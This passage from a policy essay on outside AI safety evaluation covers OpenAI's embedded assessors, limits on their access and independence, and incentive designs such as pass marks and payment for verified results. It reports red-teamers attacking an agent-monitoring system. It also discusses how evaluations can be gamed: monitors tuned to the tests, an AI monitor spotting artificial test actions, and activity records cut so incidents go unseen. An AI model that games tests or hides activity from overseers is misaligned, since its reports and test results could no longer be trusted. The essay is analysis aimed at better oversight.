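OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four firms can examine selected models, including unreleased ones, training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce is looking for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire helps to debug models during training, and its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is partly a consultant.

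NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of partners but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

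Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

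Evaluators' funding also varies. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though developers give it access to and free use of their models (METR's *Featured Research* page names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI). It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consultancy that is also its business partner. That is hard to reconcile with the principle that evaluators should take no funding from the developer, reported in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that they shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

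Access of this kind has already exposed problems that no one could have found by reading a safety framework. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses, in a project that METR published in October. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic by March. Access also creates a security risk, since a thief could target the evaluator instead of the developer. METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

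All of this is voluntary, and developers choose their evaluators. Illinois will require audits from 2028, which should make it harder for developers to end scrutiny when findings are embarrassing. But audits were also compulsory in Gujarat, where plants still bought false ones. The value of the Illinois audits will depend on who hires the auditors and how much access they have.

Even a well-placed evaluator can only report what the developer does. People will still disagree about whether it is safe enough.

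### Separate scores, averages and common measures

Better evidence won't make raters agree on what matters most, so a payer still has to decide how to combine their views. Consider two invented developers that each have an average score of 6:

| | Resistance to misuse | Control of agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Developer B | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A government that wants AI agents to run its computer systems should probably prefer B, while a company that wants a public chatbot might reasonably prefer A. Publishing separate scores lets each of them choose, but it also makes more work for buyers, and A will certainly advertise its 9.

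Averaging several raters' scores on the same issue reduces the effect of their independent errors, but not of the errors they share. Averaging scores across different issues is harder to defend, because a good score for a chatbot filter would offset a bad score for agents that escape.

A common measure works best for a few things that anyone can test the same way, such as how hard it is to break a model's safeguards. Differences in measurement caused more than half of the divergence between ESG ratings, so common measures could remove a lot of disagreement. Raters could still decide how much each result matters, as ESG raters can under European and British rules.

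But even a precise measure can leave out harm that a company causes. Berg, Jay and colleagues imagine a town in Oregon that gets all its electricity from a small hydroelectric plant. Amazon builds a data centre nearby and buys the plant's entire output, so the town has to switch to electricity from coal. Amazon can report zero emissions for the site, although its arrival caused the extra pollution. An AI developer that had to report incidents involving its own agents could similarly report fewer of them by moving the riskiest work to a contractor.

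A sensible approach would use common measures for the few things outsiders can test, give separate scores for the rest, and average scores only where several independent raters judge the same thing.

### Why a pass mark can do better than a ranking

A ranking gives even safe developers a reason to spend money on raising their scores. Suppose two equally safe developers compete for a $20 million prize that goes to the higher scorer. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected prize is $10 million. If only one spends $3 million on consultants and better documents, it becomes almost certain to win, and its expected prize rises to nearly $20 million. The other has the same incentive, so both spend $3 million. Their chances return to 50%, and together they have wasted $6 million.

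If both developers already meet the pass mark, neither gains anything from the consultants. A developer below the mark still has a reason to improve, and the payer doesn't have to decide whether a score of 21% is really better than one of 20%.

A developer that has reached the pass mark has no financial reason to do more, and one just below it has a strong reason to cheat. In Gujarat, auditors invented pollution readings just under the legal limit because that was enough to keep a plant out of trouble. A pass mark for AI should therefore depend on tests that are hard to fake, and it should rise as defences improve. Companies could already meet FAR.AI's proposed standard, but it doesn't help with dangers for which nobody has a defence.

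A smaller reward can also reduce polishing, as in the earlier model of real and presentation effort, but it may go mostly to developers that already qualify. A payer can partly avoid this by offering more for items that are harder to fake, with a large reward for surviving secret attacks and none for a published framework.

### A contract that pays only for verified results

As an example with invented figures, suppose a government buys AI agents under a contract worth $100 million a year, and $10 million of that depends on three results. A public agency assigns the testers and pays them from a pool, and a second team repeats 20% of the tests.

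- **Resistance to misuse.** The developer gets $4 million if testers with a fixed budget and secret methods can't find a universal jailbreak.
- **Monitoring.** Testers secretly add 200 harmful actions to the agents' activity, and the developer gets $4 million if its monitoring system catches at least 180.
- **Incident reporting.** Testers search a random sample of activity records for incidents. The developer gets $2 million multiplied by the share of those incidents it had already reported.

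The last payment rewards openness instead of a low number of incidents. It would favour the careful developer from the earlier invented example, which disclosed 72% of its incidents, over the careless one, which disclosed 5%. If both developers have equally impressive safety frameworks, the payments might be:

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak | None found: $4 million | Found: $0 |
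| Harmful actions caught | 188 of 200: $4 million | 120 of 200: $0 |
| Incidents reported | 72%: $1.44 million | 5%: $0.10 million |
| Published framework | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $9.44 million | $0.10 million |

A scheme that paid for frameworks would have given them the same amount.

A developer could still gain from this contract without becoming safer. If the careful developer already did all of this, it earns $9.44 million for changing nothing. The government still gets a safer product, but the payment hasn't made anyone else's product safer. A developer could also add stronger filters only to the version that the government uses. Testing the version sold to the public would prevent that, though some government systems will differ from it for good reasons.

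Developers could adapt to the monitoring test as carmakers adapted to theirs. Suppose a developer learns what kinds of harmful action testers usually add, and tunes its monitoring system to catch 95% of those but only 50% of other kinds. The system passes easily, but if real misbehaviour is evenly split between the two groups, it catches only 72.5% of it. The test avoids part of the recognition problem because it doesn't rely on the agents misbehaving during a test. But the monitoring system is probably an AI model too, and it may detect that the added actions look artificial.

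The incident payment depends on complete records. If a developer stops recording some of its agents' activity, testers can find fewer unreported incidents, so someone with access to its systems has to check what it records.

The contract also pays nothing for work that nobody knows how to test, such as preparing to keep control of much more capable systems. A developer could move its best safety researchers from that work to the three paid items and collect nearly the full $10 million, while its most serious risk grew.
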